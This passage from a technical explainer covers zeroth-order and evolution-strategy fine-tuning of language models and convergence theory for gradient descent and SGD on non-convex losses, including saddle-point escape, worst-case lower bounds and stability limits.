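For example, suppose a model has a billion parameters, and its loss has curvature 1 along 100 directions and 0.0000001 along all the others. The trace and the effective rank are then both about 200, so the random-direction method is about 200 times slower than gradient descent. A random step is still far longer than a gradient step, but nearly all the extra length lies in directions where the loss is almost flat.

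Malladi and colleagues used this idea to explain why value-only methods can fine-tune language models. Their theorem assumes a low effective rank throughout a neighbourhood of the current point, because the random steps are long. They thought measuring the effective rank of a large language model directly would take too much computation, so they relied on studies of other networks, which had found that most of the Hessian's eigenvalues were close to zero. They also observed that training far fewer parameters didn't make their method much faster, which would be surprising if the speed depended on d. Yue and colleagues make a similar argument using the sum of the Hessian's singular values. For linear regression on inputs of length 1, this sum is at most 1 for any number of parameters.

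*Learning Dynamics of Zeroth-Order Optimization* (Li, Ying and colleagues, 2026) offers another explanation, based on the model's outputs instead of its parameters. Let a be the list of slopes of one output. A gradient step changes this output by about −η(a·g), and a random-direction step changes it by about −η(a·z)(g·z). On average, the second quantity equals the first, and its typical error is around η‖a‖‖g‖, which does not contain d.

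In their experiment on a small image classifier with 29,624 parameters, Li and colleagues compared how training on one handwritten digit affected the outputs for another. With 125 random directions, the estimate was close to the exact result for a 4 and a 9, with a relative error of about 0.34, but far off for a 0 and a 1. The error matters less for similar digits because the true effect, a·g, is larger. However, this analysis drops the terms that depend on the squared length of the step, which is where d came in before. It therefore explains why small random steps have the right average effect on the outputs, but not how large the steps can safely be, which still depends on the curvature.

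### Fine-tuning without backpropagation

Malladi and colleagues tested the random-direction method on real models. Their version, MeZO, regenerates z from a random seed instead of storing it, so it uses no more memory than running the model. They fine-tuned a 13-billion-parameter OPT model on 11 language tasks, with 1,000 examples of each. MeZO took 20,000 steps per task, compared with 625 for ordinary fine-tuning with Adam. The best of three MeZO variants came within one percentage point of ordinary fine-tuning, or beat it, on seven tasks. On one of the other four, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, the best variant scored 69.6% and ordinary fine-tuning scored 83.9%.

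The researchers set these step counts as budgets, so the ratio of 32 doesn't measure the slowdown, but it is still far below 13 billion. MeZO's steps were also faster, and with a 30-billion-parameter model it needed about half as many processor-hours in total, although Malladi and colleagues warn that this depends heavily on the implementation. MeZO can also optimise accuracy directly, which backpropagation can't do because accuracy changes in jumps, but this worked less well than using the ordinary loss.

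Later, *AdaMeZO* (2026) also found a gap between the methods when fine-tuning RoBERTa-large, a model with about 350 million parameters, on 16 training examples per class. Fine-tuning with gradients averaged 73.0% over six tasks, and MeZO 64.8%. Lang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Powering Up Zeroth-Order Training via Subspace Gradient Orthogonalization*, narrowed the gap by searching a random low-dimensional subspace at each step. On one sentiment task, their method matched MeZO's accuracy with about a quarter as many evaluations. The method works because the gradients in fine-tuning lie mostly in a small number of directions.

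Evolution strategies apply the same idea to a population of random changes. Each round adds different random noise to several copies of the model, scores the copies, and moves the original model toward the noise in the high-scoring copies and away from the noise in the low-scoring ones. Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025) used this method in *Evolution Strategies at Scale* to fine-tune all the parameters of models with up to 8 billion of them. They used a population of only 30, while earlier studies had used 10,000 or more on much smaller networks.

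The task was Countdown, an arithmetic puzzle in which the model must combine given numbers to reach a target. For example, it can make 950 from 100, 50, 6 and 3 as 100 × (6 + 3) + 50. The comparison was with PPO and GRPO, the two most common reinforcement learning methods for language models:

| Model | Before | PPO | GRPO (better of two settings) | Evolution strategies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5 0.5B | 0.1% | 0.3% | 0.5% | 14.4% |
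| Qwen-2.5 1.5B | 0.7% | 14.2% | 14.8% | 37.3% |
| Qwen-2.5 3B | 10.0% | 20.1% | 32.5% | 60.5% |
| Qwen-2.5 7B | 31.2% | 55.1% | 54.2% | 66.8% |
| Llama-3.2 1B | 0.4% | 11.2% | 14.5% | 16.8% |
| Llama-3.2 3B | 3.2% | 35.3% | 39.4% | 51.6% |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 8.1% | 42.8% | 51.3% | 61.2% |

Each method used the same total number of scored answers to training questions. Qiu and colleagues used one fixed group of settings for every evolution run. For each reinforcement learning run, they searched a small grid of learning rates and penalties for drifting from the original model, and kept the best result. This tuning should have favoured reinforcement learning, although a wider search might have found better settings. The results come from a single kind of puzzle.

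The results don't show that evolution strategies beat gradient descent on an ordinary loss. PPO and GRPO use backpropagation, but not through the grader, so their only information about an answer's quality is a single reward. They therefore lose much of backpropagation's d-fold advantage in information. Qiu and colleagues suggest that evolution strategies are also less noisy, because they randomise the parameters once per answer, while reinforcement learning makes a random choice at every token.

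*Hyper-ES* (2026), however, calls direct evolution strategies "ineffective and unstable" at the scale of large language models. It bases this on the fact that a random direction is almost always nearly perpendicular to the useful ones. With a billion parameters, the cosine of the angle between z and g is typically about 0.00003. But the same is true of MeZO's random directions, and the effective-rank calculation shows that a long random step can still make useful progress without doing much harm if the loss is almost flat in most directions. *Hyper-ES* proposes searching only among combinations of known descent directions, which may well be more efficient.

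### Pretraining on values alone

In *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale*, Sarkar, Fellows and colleagues (2025) tried the harder problem of training a language model from scratch. They made large populations practical by building the noise for each weight matrix from much smaller matrices. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, the simplest version needs 8,192 random numbers instead of 16.8 million, and the hardware can evaluate many copies of the model together. This made training about a hundred times faster for models with a billion parameters.

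The pretraining experiment used a small recurrent network with 8-bit integer weights, which reads text one character at a time and carries forward a summary of what it has read. With populations ranging from 2 to 1,048,576, the network reached a test loss of 3.40 bits per byte. Lower is better, and assigning equal probability to all 256 possible bytes would score 8. A Transformer, the standard design for language models, reached 3.58 when trained with backpropagation and SGD.

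The experiment shows that stable pretraining without gradients is possible, but not that evolution strategies are the better training method. The two networks had different architectures and number formats, and developers rarely train Transformers with plain SGD. Both scores are also poor compared with those of large language models, which typically score below 1 on English text. Sarkar and colleagues found that pretraining needed large populations, and concluded that two-evaluation methods such as MeZO were unsuitable for pretraining.

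They also proved that evolution strategies can amount to following the local slope. If the noise in each parameter shrinks faster than 1/√d as the model grows, the average update approaches the gradient. Larger noise makes the update depend on a wider region. In a separate experiment on a 7-billion-parameter model, Qiu and colleagues used noise of 0.001, well above 1/√d, which is about 0.000012 for a model of that size. This fits their hypothesis that evolution strategies work partly by smoothing out a jagged reward, though they had no direct evidence for it.

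### Random guessing around pretrained weights

Gan and Isola (*Neural Thickets*, 2026) went further and removed the repeated updates. They added random noise to the parameters of thousands of copies of a pretrained model, kept the 50 that did best on a small training set, and combined their answers by voting. For models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters, this mostly matched or beat PPO, GRPO and evolution strategies with the same training compute.

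To explain this, they measured the density of good solutions around the pretrained weights:

δ(m) = the probability that s(w + noise) ≥ s(w) + m

Here s is the model's score on a task and m is the required improvement. Across Qwen models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, the density, meaning the share of nearby models that are good enough, rose steadily with size. The chance of finding such a model by guessing depends on this density. If 1% of nearby models are good enough, 300 guesses have a 95% chance of finding at least one. If only one in a billion is, 5,000 guesses have a 0.0005% chance.

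The voting accounts for a large part of the result. A single best guess did much worse than 50 together, and PPO and GRPO also improved when their answers were chosen by a vote over 50 attempts. Some of the gains were superficial. When Gan and Isola used guessing to improve a 3-billion-parameter model on GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics problems, answers that had been right but in the wrong format accounted for 19.0 percentage points of the final accuracy, and newly correct answers for 12.3. GRPO also gained a lot from fixing the format.

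Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) repeated the search on 18 language models in *On Potentiality and Actuality of Foundation Models*. For each model, they tried 300 random changes, kept the best 20, and tested those again on new questions. On GSM8K, at least one of the 20 still helped in 12 of the 18 models. On average, only a fifth of the 20 still helped, so many of the apparent improvements had been luck.

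They then tried nine other behaviours, such as answering in a particular language or applying a letter cipher. Random search found an improvement that held up in only 8 of the 18 models. To see why, they measured how far they could alter a successful adjustment to a model's internal values before it stopped producing the behaviour. In those eight models, random search succeeded more often when this margin was wider, with a rank correlation of 0.43. Over all 18 models, the success rate rose from zero in the narrowest quarter of cases to 17% in the widest quarter. Good solutions are therefore dense around pretrained weights for only some tasks.

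### Why pretraining makes the search easier

Random guessing achieved almost nothing when Gan and Isola applied it to untrained networks. They reproduced the contrast with trained networks using a small network that predicts the next value of a curve. Before training, random changes to its weights barely altered the shape of its predictions. After it had trained on a mixture of lines, waves and other curves, random changes produced many different plausible continuations, some of which fitted a new line well. After it had trained on lines alone, it already predicted them so well that random changes could not improve the results.

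Gröger and colleagues found that a simple change is often enough to adapt a pretrained language model. They added one list of numbers to the internal values at each layer, the same for every input, and trained only those numbers. Averaged over 17 tasks and 18 models, accuracy rose from 62.0% to 74.6%. LoRA, a standard fine-tuning method with about 200 times as many trainable parameters on one of the models, reached 74.5%. Because the added numbers don't depend on the input, the model's ability to tell one question from another must still come entirely from the pretrained network.

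This ability takes time to form. In saved versions of a 7-billion-parameter model, the fixed adjustment raised accuracy on text classification from 57% to 86% after 9 billion tokens of pretraining. On science questions, it did no better than always giving the most common answer until about 105 billion tokens. Before that point, the model had apparently learned little that a small adjustment could bring out. The wording of the task also matters, because MeZO worked only when a prompt made the task resemble the text prediction the model had learned in pretraining.

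Fine-tuning can require far less information than pretraining. A 20,000-step MeZO run on a 66-billion-parameter model can be reconstructed from the original model, a random seed and one two-byte number per step. Those numbers take up about 40 kilobytes, while the model's weights, at two bytes each, take up 132 gigabytes. Forty kilobytes can be enough to adapt a model to a task it can nearly do already, but it is far too little to specify everything a network learns in pretraining. A gradient provides d numbers per step, one for each parameter, and the evolution strategy that pretrained a network from scratch used up to a million evaluations per step.

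Gan and Isola expect the easy gains to run out. Accuracy levelled off as they increased the number of guesses and the size of the models. They suggest that larger improvements may lie farther from the pretrained weights, where good solutions could again be rare and finding them might again require gradients.

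## What does it guarantee when the objective is not convex?

With a small enough step size, gradient descent on a smooth loss always reaches a point where the gradient is nearly zero, though the loss there can still be high. The bound on the number of steps is the same for a billion parameters as for two. A random starting point or a little added noise gets gradient descent past most kinds of saddle point. But unless P = NP, no efficient method can find even a local minimum of every smooth non-convex loss. Few computer scientists believe that P = NP, which would mean that every problem whose solutions are quick to check is also quick to solve.

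### Proving the descent lemma

Sutherland (2024) shows in the lecture notes *Optimization* that a loss with second derivatives is β-smooth, meaning its gradient changes at a rate of at most β, exactly when every eigenvalue of its Hessian lies between −β and β.

The proof of the descent lemma compares the real change in the loss with the change that the slopes at w predict. Suppose a step moves the parameters by δ. A fraction s of the way along, the gradient differs from ∇L(w) by at most βs‖δ‖, so the loss is changing at a rate within βs‖δ‖² of the predicted rate, ⟨∇L(w), δ⟩. Adding up these differences over the whole step gives at most

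∫₀¹ βs‖δ‖² ds = (β/2)‖δ‖²

Gradient descent takes δ = −η∇L(w), and so

L(w − η∇L(w)) ≤ L(w) − η(1 − ηβ/2)‖∇L(w)‖²

The loss therefore falls at every step if η is below 2/β and the gradient isn't zero. (Real training often exceeds this limit.) The guaranteed fall is largest at η = 1/β, where it equals ‖∇L(w)‖²/(2β). The proof doesn't use convexity.

### From single steps to a nearly flat point

Let Δ be the gap between the starting loss and the infimum of the loss, the level it can approach but never go below. The loss can't fall by more than Δ in total. With η = 1/β, every step from a point where the gradient's length is more than ε lowers the loss by more than ε²/(2β). Gradient descent must therefore reach a point where the gradient's length is at most ε within

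T = 2βΔ/ε²

steps. For example, if β = 100, Δ = 10 and ε = 0.01, each step lowers the loss by at least 5 × 10⁻⁷ until the gradient is that small, which can't go on for more than 2 × 10⁷ steps. Halving ε makes the bound four times as large. Pilanci, in *Gradient descent on nonconvex smooth functions*, gets the same bound by summing the descent lemma over all the steps, and also shows that the gradient tends to zero if the run continues forever.

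The number of parameters, d, doesn't appear in the bound, but it can still affect the bound through β, which may grow with d. In the earlier example of a model whose output is the sum of 1,000 parameters, β was 1,000.

The bound also doesn't limit how high the final loss can be. A slope of 0.01 that continues for a distance of 1,000 lowers the loss by 10. A run that starts at the top of this slope meets the target of ε = 0.01 before its first step, even though its loss is 10 higher than at the bottom.

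A small gradient also doesn't show whether a point is near a minimum, a saddle or a maximum. Pilanci gives the example ¼Σ(wᵢ² − 1)², which is stationary wherever every parameter is −1, 0 or 1. With 20 parameters, it has about 3.5 billion stationary points, of which only about a million are minima, all with a loss of zero. The point where every parameter is 0 is a local maximum with a loss of 5.

### When a small gradient does mean a low loss

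The tangent plane of a convex loss never rises above the loss itself. If w* is a minimum, this implies

L(w) − L(w*) ≤ ‖∇L(w)‖ · ‖w − w*‖

so a gradient of length 0.01 at a distance of 10 from the minimum means that the loss is within 0.1 of its lowest value. Sutherland also proves a bound on the loss itself. With η = 1/β, after T steps on a convex loss,

L(w_T) − L(w*) ≤ β‖w₀ − w*‖²/(2T)

With β = 100 and a start 10 units from the minimum, 500,000 steps are enough to get within 0.01 of the lowest loss.

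Some non-convex losses allow an even stronger guarantee. The Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition requires that, for some positive μ,

½‖∇L(w)‖² ≥ μ(L(w) − L*)

where L* is the lowest loss. In other words, the loss can be high only where the gradient is large. Every stationary point is then a global minimum. Combining this condition with the descent lemma shows that each step with η = 1/β multiplies the remaining gap by at most 1 − μ/β. If β = 100 and μ = 1, a gap of 10 shrinks to 0.01 within 688 steps, and each further factor of ten takes about 229 more.

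The loss ½(vw − 1)² is a simple non-convex example. It is zero along the whole curve vw = 1, and half the squared length of its gradient equals (v² + w²) times the loss. The condition therefore holds with μ = 1 wherever v² + w² is at least 1. It fails near (0, 0), which is a saddle point with a loss of ½.

*Gradient Descent Converges to Minimizers* (Lee, Simchowitz and colleagues, 2016) uses a more general condition that only has to hold near a stationary point. It requires the gradient's length to be at least a positive constant times the gap between the objective's value and its value at the stationary point, raised to a power a less than 1. The Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition is the case a = ½. Every analytic function, meaning one that equals a power series around each point, satisfies the general condition for some a.

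Near a minimum, the remaining distance shrinks exponentially if a is at most ½, but more slowly if a is larger. For example, ¼w⁴ has a = ¾ because it is very flat around its minimum. Starting from w = 1 with η = 0.1, gradient descent takes about 50,000 steps to reach w = 0.01 on ¼w⁴, compared with 44 on ½w².

### The price of noise

Ghadimi and Lan (2013) analysed SGD in *Stochastic First- and Zeroth-order Methods for Nonconvex Stochastic Programming*. They assumed that the loss is β-smooth and bounded below, and that the estimates are right on average, with noise whose average squared length is at most σ². For η up to 1/β, summing the noisy version of the descent bound over T steps gives

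average expected ‖∇L‖² ≤ 2Δ/(ηT) + βησ²

Taking more steps shrinks 2Δ/(ηT) but leaves βησ² unchanged, so η must shrink too. Setting η = ε²/(2βσ²) makes the noise term ε²/2, and the other term is just as small after

T = 8βΔσ²/ε⁴

steps. With the same β, Δ and ε as before and σ = 1, that comes to 8 × 10¹¹ steps, or 40,000 times as many as with exact gradients. Halving ε now makes the bound 16 times as large.

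Larger batches reduce the number of steps but not the amount of data. Averaging the gradient over 20,000 independent examples divides σ² by 20,000. The bound then falls to 4 × 10⁷ steps, which still use 8 × 10¹¹ examples in total. Beyond that batch size, η is at its limit of 1/β, so adding more examples hardly reduces the number of steps.

The noise also makes it hard to tell which step reached the flattest point, since SGD only estimates the gradient. Ghadimi and Lan therefore return the parameters from a randomly chosen step. The average squared gradient norm over all the steps is small, so its expected value at a random step is too. To make the result more reliable, they run the method several times and compare the results using extra gradient estimates.

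### Could a different method do better?

Without further assumptions on the loss, no method that uses only losses and gradients can improve on the ε⁻² rate. Arjevani, Foster and colleagues (2019), in *Lower Bounds for Non-Convex Stochastic Optimization*, credit this result to Yair Carmon and colleagues, who built a function whose relevant parameters form a chain. At the start, only the first has a non-zero slope. Moving it gives the next one a non-zero slope, and so on, so each query reveals at most one new parameter in the chain. Any point with a small enough gradient has non-zero values for a number of these parameters proportional to βΔ/ε². The function therefore needs at least that many parameters, so the result doesn't rule out faster methods when d is small.

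Arjevani and colleagues extended the chain to noisy gradients. They put all the noise on the next link, so a query reveals it only with probability about ε²/σ². With σ = 1 and ε = 0.01, each link then takes about 10,000 queries. Multiplying the number of links by the number of queries per link gives a lower bound proportional to βΔσ²/ε⁴, which matches the SGD rate. The bound holds for every randomised algorithm that receives unbiased gradient estimates of bounded variance, even one that also receives exact loss values.

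On convex losses, the number of queries needed for optimisation and the number needed to average out the noise add instead of multiplying. For the running example, ignoring constants and logarithms, the best method needs about 3,000 queries for optimisation and 10,000 for the noise. The non-convex lower bound is around 10¹¹ queries.

Methods can improve on the ε⁻⁴ rate if the gradient of a fixed batch changes only gradually, in the mean-squared sense, as the parameters move. An algorithm can then compute the gradient of the same batch at the old and new parameters and use the difference to update a running estimate of the gradient. The difference contains little noise when the step is short. This technique, called variance reduction, lowers the rate to ε⁻³, which Arjevani and colleagues proved is the best possible under that assumption.

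Extra smoothness of the loss helps too. If the Hessian changes by at most a fixed multiple of the distance moved, more elaborate gradient methods achieve a rate of ε^(−7/4). One of them, also by Carmon and colleagues, runs accelerated gradient descent as if the loss were convex. When the observed values show otherwise, it uses them to find a direction that lowers the loss. If the third derivatives change gradually as well, the rate improves to ε^(−5/3), up to a logarithmic factor.

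Until 2026, nobody knew whether these faster rates were optimal, because the best lower bounds were ε^(−12/7) and ε^(−8/5). Zhou (2026) closed both gaps in *Sharp First-Order Lower Bounds for Higher-Order Smooth Nonconvex Optimization*, using a construction found with the help of ChatGPT 5.5 Pro. The construction replaces each link of the chain with a block of parameters. Each block affects only the first parameter of the next, and it does so through parameters near its own end. A method therefore has to work through most of a block before it can get any information about the next.

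Zhou's result covers only deterministic methods. Its proof can choose the difficult function in response to a method's queries, an argument that doesn't work for methods that make random choices after the function is fixed. *Matching Randomized First-Order Bounds for Higher-Order Smooth Nonconvex Optimization* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) proves the ε^(−5/3) lower bound for randomised methods too. An AI research system called Colombo, which runs on GPT-5.6 Sol, did almost all of the work. The bound holds for any fixed number of smooth derivatives from three upward, so assuming more smoothness doesn't improve the exponent.

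| Gradients | Loss | Best rate | At ε = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | β-smooth | ε⁻² | 10,000 |
| Exact | Also has a smooth Hessian | ε^(−7/4) | 3,200 |
| Exact | Also has smooth third derivatives | ε^(−5/3) | 2,200 |
| Exact | β-smooth and convex | ε⁻¹ | 100 |
| Noisy | β-smooth | ε⁻⁴ | 100 million |
| Noisy, with mean-squared smoothness | β-smooth | ε⁻³ | 1 million |
| Noisy | β-smooth and convex | ε⁻² | 10,000 |

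The last column ignores constants and logarithms. These rates are for the worst functions in each class, which can have a very large number of parameters. Zhang and colleagues' proof uses up to about ε^(−47/3) parameters, or 10³¹ for ε = 0.01. With few parameters, methods can do better. Zhou cites a method that takes about d^(1/4)ε^(−13/8) gradient evaluations, where d is the number of parameters. This is fewer than ε^(−7/4) when d is less than about ε^(−1/2), which is 100 for ε = 0.0001.

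### Why random starts avoid saddle points

The rates above are for reaching any nearly stationary point, including one near a saddle. In practice, gradient descent rarely converges to a saddle. For example, ½(a² − b²) has a saddle at (0, 0), and with η = 0.1, each step multiplies a by 0.9 and b by 1.1. The parameters converge to the saddle only if b starts at exactly 0. Even if b starts at one millionth, it grows to 1 in 145 steps.

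Lee and colleagues proved that gradient descent has zero probability of converging to any given strict saddle if η is less than 1/β and the starting point is drawn from a continuous distribution, such as a Gaussian. A strict saddle is a stationary point where the Hessian has at least one negative eigenvalue. Their definition includes most local maxima.

The proof begins with points near the saddle. Those from which gradient descent converges to the saddle lie on a surface with fewer dimensions than the whole space, like the line b = 0 in the example, and such a surface has zero volume. Gradient descent from a more distant start converges to the saddle only if it reaches this surface after some number of steps, so the proof must also show that the set of all such starts has zero volume.

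This follows because the update is invertible when η is less than 1/β. If the update sent two different points w and w′ to the same point, the distance between them would equal η‖∇L(w) − ∇L(w′)‖. But β-smoothness limits that to ηβ‖w − w′‖, which is less than ‖w − w′‖. Since the update never maps a region with positive volume onto a set of zero volume, the points that reach the surface after any given number of steps form a set of zero volume.

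If every saddle is strict and isolated and gradient descent converges, it converges to a local minimum with probability one. *Gradient Descent Only Converges to Minimizers* (2016) extended the result to saddles that form continuous sets and to losses that aren't smooth everywhere. *First-order Methods Almost Always Avoid Saddle Points* (2017) covered several related methods, including one that updates a block of parameters at a time. Lee and colleagues warn that methods which search for the best step size at each point can still get stuck at a saddle.

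### How long the escape can take

These theorems don't bound how long gradient descent spends near a saddle. In *Gradient Descent Can Take Exponential Time to Escape Saddle Points*, Du, Lee and colleagues (2017) built a smooth function on which gradient descent must pass d saddles, one after another. From a random start in a cube, it stays well away from every local minimum for a number of steps that grows exponentially with d.

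The delay builds up because the parameter needed to escape a later saddle shrinks while gradient descent is still near the earlier ones. Suppose every parameter starts at 0.1. Each one is multiplied by 0.9 per step until gradient descent reaches its saddle, then by 1.1 per step until it reaches 1, when the next parameter starts to grow. Passing the first three saddles takes about 24, 51 and 107 steps respectively. Ten saddles take about 37,000 steps in total, and twenty take about 64 million.

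Du and colleagues' function needs many parameters to cause a long delay. They also describe two-parameter cases, but in these the starting point is either in an extremely thin band or extremely far from the saddle, which would be unusual in practice. *Notes on Worst-case Inefficiency of Gradient Descent Even in R^2* (Zuo, 2020) gives a two-parameter example meant to avoid such conditions.

A little noise solves this problem. If random pushes kept every waiting parameter in the example at 0.01 or more, each saddle would take at most 49 steps, and all twenty would take fewer than 1,000. In *How to Escape Saddle Points Efficiently*, Jin, Ge and colleagues (2017) analysed a method that adds noise only if it hasn't done so recently and the gradient is small. It moves the parameters to a random point in a small ball around their current position, then continues with ordinary gradient descent. The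 points from which it would stay stuck form a thin band around the saddle, so a random push is very unlikely to land there.

Jin and colleagues assume that the Hessian changes by at most ρ times the distance moved. Their method then finds a point where the gradient's length is at most ε and no eigenvalue of the Hessian is below −√(ρε). With ρ = 1 and ε = 0.01, the curvature is at least −0.1 in every direction. Finding an ordinary stationary point takes a number of steps proportional to βΔ/ε², and their method takes that number times the fourth power of a logarithm that includes d. For a billion parameters, (ln d)⁴ is about 184,000, but an earlier analysis of noisy gradient descent gave a step count of at least d⁴, which would be 10³⁶.

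In 2019, Jin and colleagues proved a similar result for SGD with added noise, at a rate of about ε⁻⁴, if the gradient estimates change smoothly with the parameters. SGD's own batch noise might not be enough for such a proof, because it can be weak or absent in the direction that leads off the saddle.

### Flatter saddles

A saddle is non-strict if its Hessian has no negative eigenvalue. Some directions then have zero curvature, and whether the loss falls along them depends on higher derivatives. The simplest case is w³/3, which is stationary at 0 but decreases without bound as w becomes more negative. With η = 0.1, gradient descent from w = 1 moves to 0.9, then 0.819, and keeps approaching 0 without crossing it. The same happens from any start between 0 and 10, so a random start can easily lead to a point that isn't a minimum.

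Lee and colleagues' proof doesn't apply to the point w = 0 because small deviations from it don't grow exponentially in any direction under the update. The guarantee for the noisy method doesn't rule out this point either, because the gradient there is zero and the curvature isn't negative, so the point already satisfies the guarantee.

Other non-strict saddles repel gradient descent from almost every starting point. Pilanci's example is the monkey saddle x³ − 3xy², whose Hessian at (0, 0) is entirely zero. Gradient descent approaches the origin along the positive x-axis, but a small deviation in y grows and eventually carries it away. The strict-saddle theorem doesn't distinguish between these two kinds of non-strict saddle, so each case needs its own analysis.

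*Convergence of gradient descent for learning linear neural networks* (2021) notes that linear neural networks, which only multiply their inputs by matrices, can have non-strict saddles when they have three or more layers. The corresponding saddles in two-layer networks are strict.

Networks with a single weight per layer illustrate the difference. At the origin, the Hessian of the two-weight loss ½(vw − 1)² has an eigenvalue of −1, while the Hessian of the three-weight loss ½(uvw − 1)² is zero. If all the weights start at 0.01 and the step size η is 0.1, the weights take a little over 40 steps to reach 0.5 in the two-weight network and nearly 1,000 in the three-weight network.

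### Extending the argument to attention networks

Lee and colleagues' proof also relies on β-smoothness, which doesn't hold globally for deep networks. In a network with one hidden layer, for example, the curvature with respect to the output weights grows with the input weights, which have no upper limit. Without smoothness, an update can map a whole region to a single point.

*Non-Singularity of the Gradient Descent Map for Neural Networks* (Crăciun and Ghoshdastidar, 2025) gives an example with one parameter. The loss is ½w⁴ − 3w² + 8 between −2 and 2, and w² elsewhere. With step size η = 0.5, gradient descent from any start beyond ±2 reaches 0, a local maximum, in one step and stays there. With η = 0.25, the first step only goes halfway to 0, so different starts beyond ±2 land on different points.

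They proved that this kind of squashing is very rare for neural networks. Their theorem covers networks with fully connected layers, convolutional layers and the softmax attention layers central to language models. The functions between the layers can have kinks, as max(t, 0) does. For almost every step size, including sizes above 1/β, if a set has zero volume, then the set of points that one update sends into it also has zero volume. The same is true for SGD, because each of its steps is a gradient step on the loss of one batch.

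This removes an important obstacle, but it doesn't prove that gradient descent avoids all the saddles of these networks. That would also require the set of saddles to have zero volume, which earlier work had established for overparameterised networks only when their functions are smooth. Crăciun and Ghoshdastidar also leave out residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output and are standard in language models, but they expect that extension to be routine. Recurrent networks would need a new argument, because they use the same weights several times.

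### How hard the worst cases are

Recognising a local minimum can be hard even when the formula for the loss is simple. Fearnley and colleagues cite a 1987 proof by Katta Murty and Santosh Kabadi that deciding whether a given point is a local minimum is co-NP-hard. The problem is therefore at least as hard as confirming that a logical formula is false for every assignment of its variables, which no known algorithm does efficiently in all cases.

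Flat stationary points cause the difficulty. The loss a⁴ + b⁴ − 4a²b² has zero slope and zero curvature at the origin. Changing either parameter alone raises the loss, but changing both by the same amount lowers it. With d parameters, there are 2^d combinations that might have to change together, and the derivatives at the origin up to third order don't show which. The strict-saddle assumption rules out these cases, so Lee and colleagues' result doesn't conflict with the hardness proof.

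Fearnley and colleagues studied the easier task of finding a point where gradient descent stops. The input is a description of how to compute the loss and its gradient, along with a bounded region, a step size and a tolerance ε. The goal is to find a point from which the next step moves by at most ε. Such a point always exists on a bounded region, and checking a proposed answer takes one step of gradient descent.

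They proved that this task is complete for PPAD ∩ PLS, the set of problems that belong to both of two classes. "Complete" means that the task belongs to the set and that every other problem in the set can be translated into it. The two classes contain problems that always have a solution, for different reasons:

- PLS covers local search. Each candidate in a huge finite set has a score, and a rule proposes another candidate to move to. The task is to find a candidate for which the rule gives no improvement, and there must be one because scores can't improve forever in a finite set.
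- PPAD covers the search for the end of a path. Arrows join a huge set of points into paths and loops, with at most one arrow into each point and one out of it. The task is to find another endpoint when given the start of one path, and there must be one because the path has to stop somewhere.

A description of length n can define 2ⁿ candidates or points, so following improvements from candidate to candidate, or arrows from point to point, may take exponentially long. Finding a point where gradient descent stops is a problem in PLS because the steps lower the loss. It is also in PPAD because a stopping point is a fixed point of the update, and finding a fixed point of a continuous function can be turned into finding the end of a path.

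A fast algorithm for finding a point where gradient descent stops could always solve at least one of any pair of problems, one from PLS and one from PPAD. The hardness result holds even when the objective has only two parameters, confined to a square.

This hardness result is consistent with the bound of 2βΔ/ε² steps, which is polynomial in 1/ε, because complexity theorists measure running time against the length of the input, and a very small ε takes few digits to write down. If ε = 2⁻ⁿ, it takes about n binary digits, but 1/ε² is 4ⁿ, which is about a million for n = 10 and about 10³⁰ for n = 50. The hardness result depends on this exponentially fine precision. With a coarser tolerance, such as 1/n, gradient descent solves the problem in polynomial time, as Fearnley and colleagues point out. Convex problems remain tractable even at very fine precision. Training a neural network rarely requires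 a gradient as small as 2⁻⁵⁰, so this particular result is no reason to expect training to fail.

### Where SGD spends its time in the long run

SGD can converge to a single point if its steps shrink suitably. Most practical training runs use larger steps, and if the step size η stays constant, SGD keeps wandering, as Malick (2026) explains in the talk *How long until SGD finds the global minimum of a non-convex function?*. SGD still spends most of its time near stationary points.

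Azizian, Iutzeler and colleagues (2024) answered this for small step sizes in *What is the long-run distribution of stochastic gradient descent?* They divided the stationary points into connected groups and gave each group an energy E, which depends on both the loss and the noise. In the long run, the share of time that SGD spends near a group is roughly proportional to

exp(−E/η)

How often SGD visits each group of critical points follows the Boltzmann–Gibbs distribution from physics, with the step size η as the temperature. If the energies of two groups differ by 0.1, SGD visits the lower one about 2.7 times as often when η = 0.1, and about 22,000 times as often when η = 0.01. For every group of saddles or maxima, there is a group of local minima that SGD visits exponentially more often.

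The group with the lowest energy need not contain the global minimum, because strong noise can drive SGD out of a deep valley. In the earlier loss w⁴/4 − w³/3 − w², the valleys at −1 and 2 have depths of 0.42 and 2.67, measured from the peak between them. With one parameter and Gaussian noise of variance σ², the energy needed to climb out of a valley of depth h is about 2h/σ². If the variance is 1 everywhere, that is 0.83 for the shallow valley and 5.33 for the deep one, and SGD ends up mostly in the deep one. If the variance in the deep valley is 10 instead, the energy needed to leave it falls to 0.53, and SGD ends up mostly in the shallow valley, even though the loss there is much higher.

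SGD can also take impractically many steps to reach its long-run behaviour. Ignoring other factors, the time it takes to climb out of a valley grows as exp(E/η). For the shallow valley, that is about 4,000 steps when η = 0.1 but 10³⁶ steps when η = 0.01. Azizian, Iutzeler and colleagues (2025), in *The global convergence time of stochastic gradient descent in non-convex landscapes*, proved matching upper and lower bounds on the time SGD takes to reach a global minimum. This time depends largely on the hardest set of obstacles that SGD may have to cross on the way.

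The 2024 analysis assumes that the loss is β-smooth and grows without limit far from the origin, and that there is some gradient noise in every direction at every point. The noise condition is hard to meet for an overparameterised model. With n training examples, the batch noise spans at most n − 1 dimensions, so if there are at least as many parameters as examples, some directions have no noise. If the model can fit every example exactly under a squared loss, every example's gradient is zero at that fit, so the noise vanishes and SGD can stay there permanently.

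## Do these guarantees describe how networks are really trained?

These guarantees mostly don't describe how networks are trained, because practical training uses larger steps than they allow. The descent lemma guarantees a falling loss only while the sharpness, the Hessian's largest eigenvalue, stays below 2/η. When researchers trained networks with full-batch gradient descent, the sharpness usually rose to that limit and stayed there. The loss then went up and down from step to step but still fell over the long run. Theorists can now explain much of this behaviour, but not why the sharpness rises.

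### The stability limit

On the one-parameter loss ½Sx², which has curvature S everywhere, the slope is Sx and each step gives

x ← (1 − ηS)x

If ηS is between 1 and 2, x overshoots the minimum at every step but lands closer to it. If ηS is more than 2, x lands further away each time and the run diverges, so the limit on S is 2/η.

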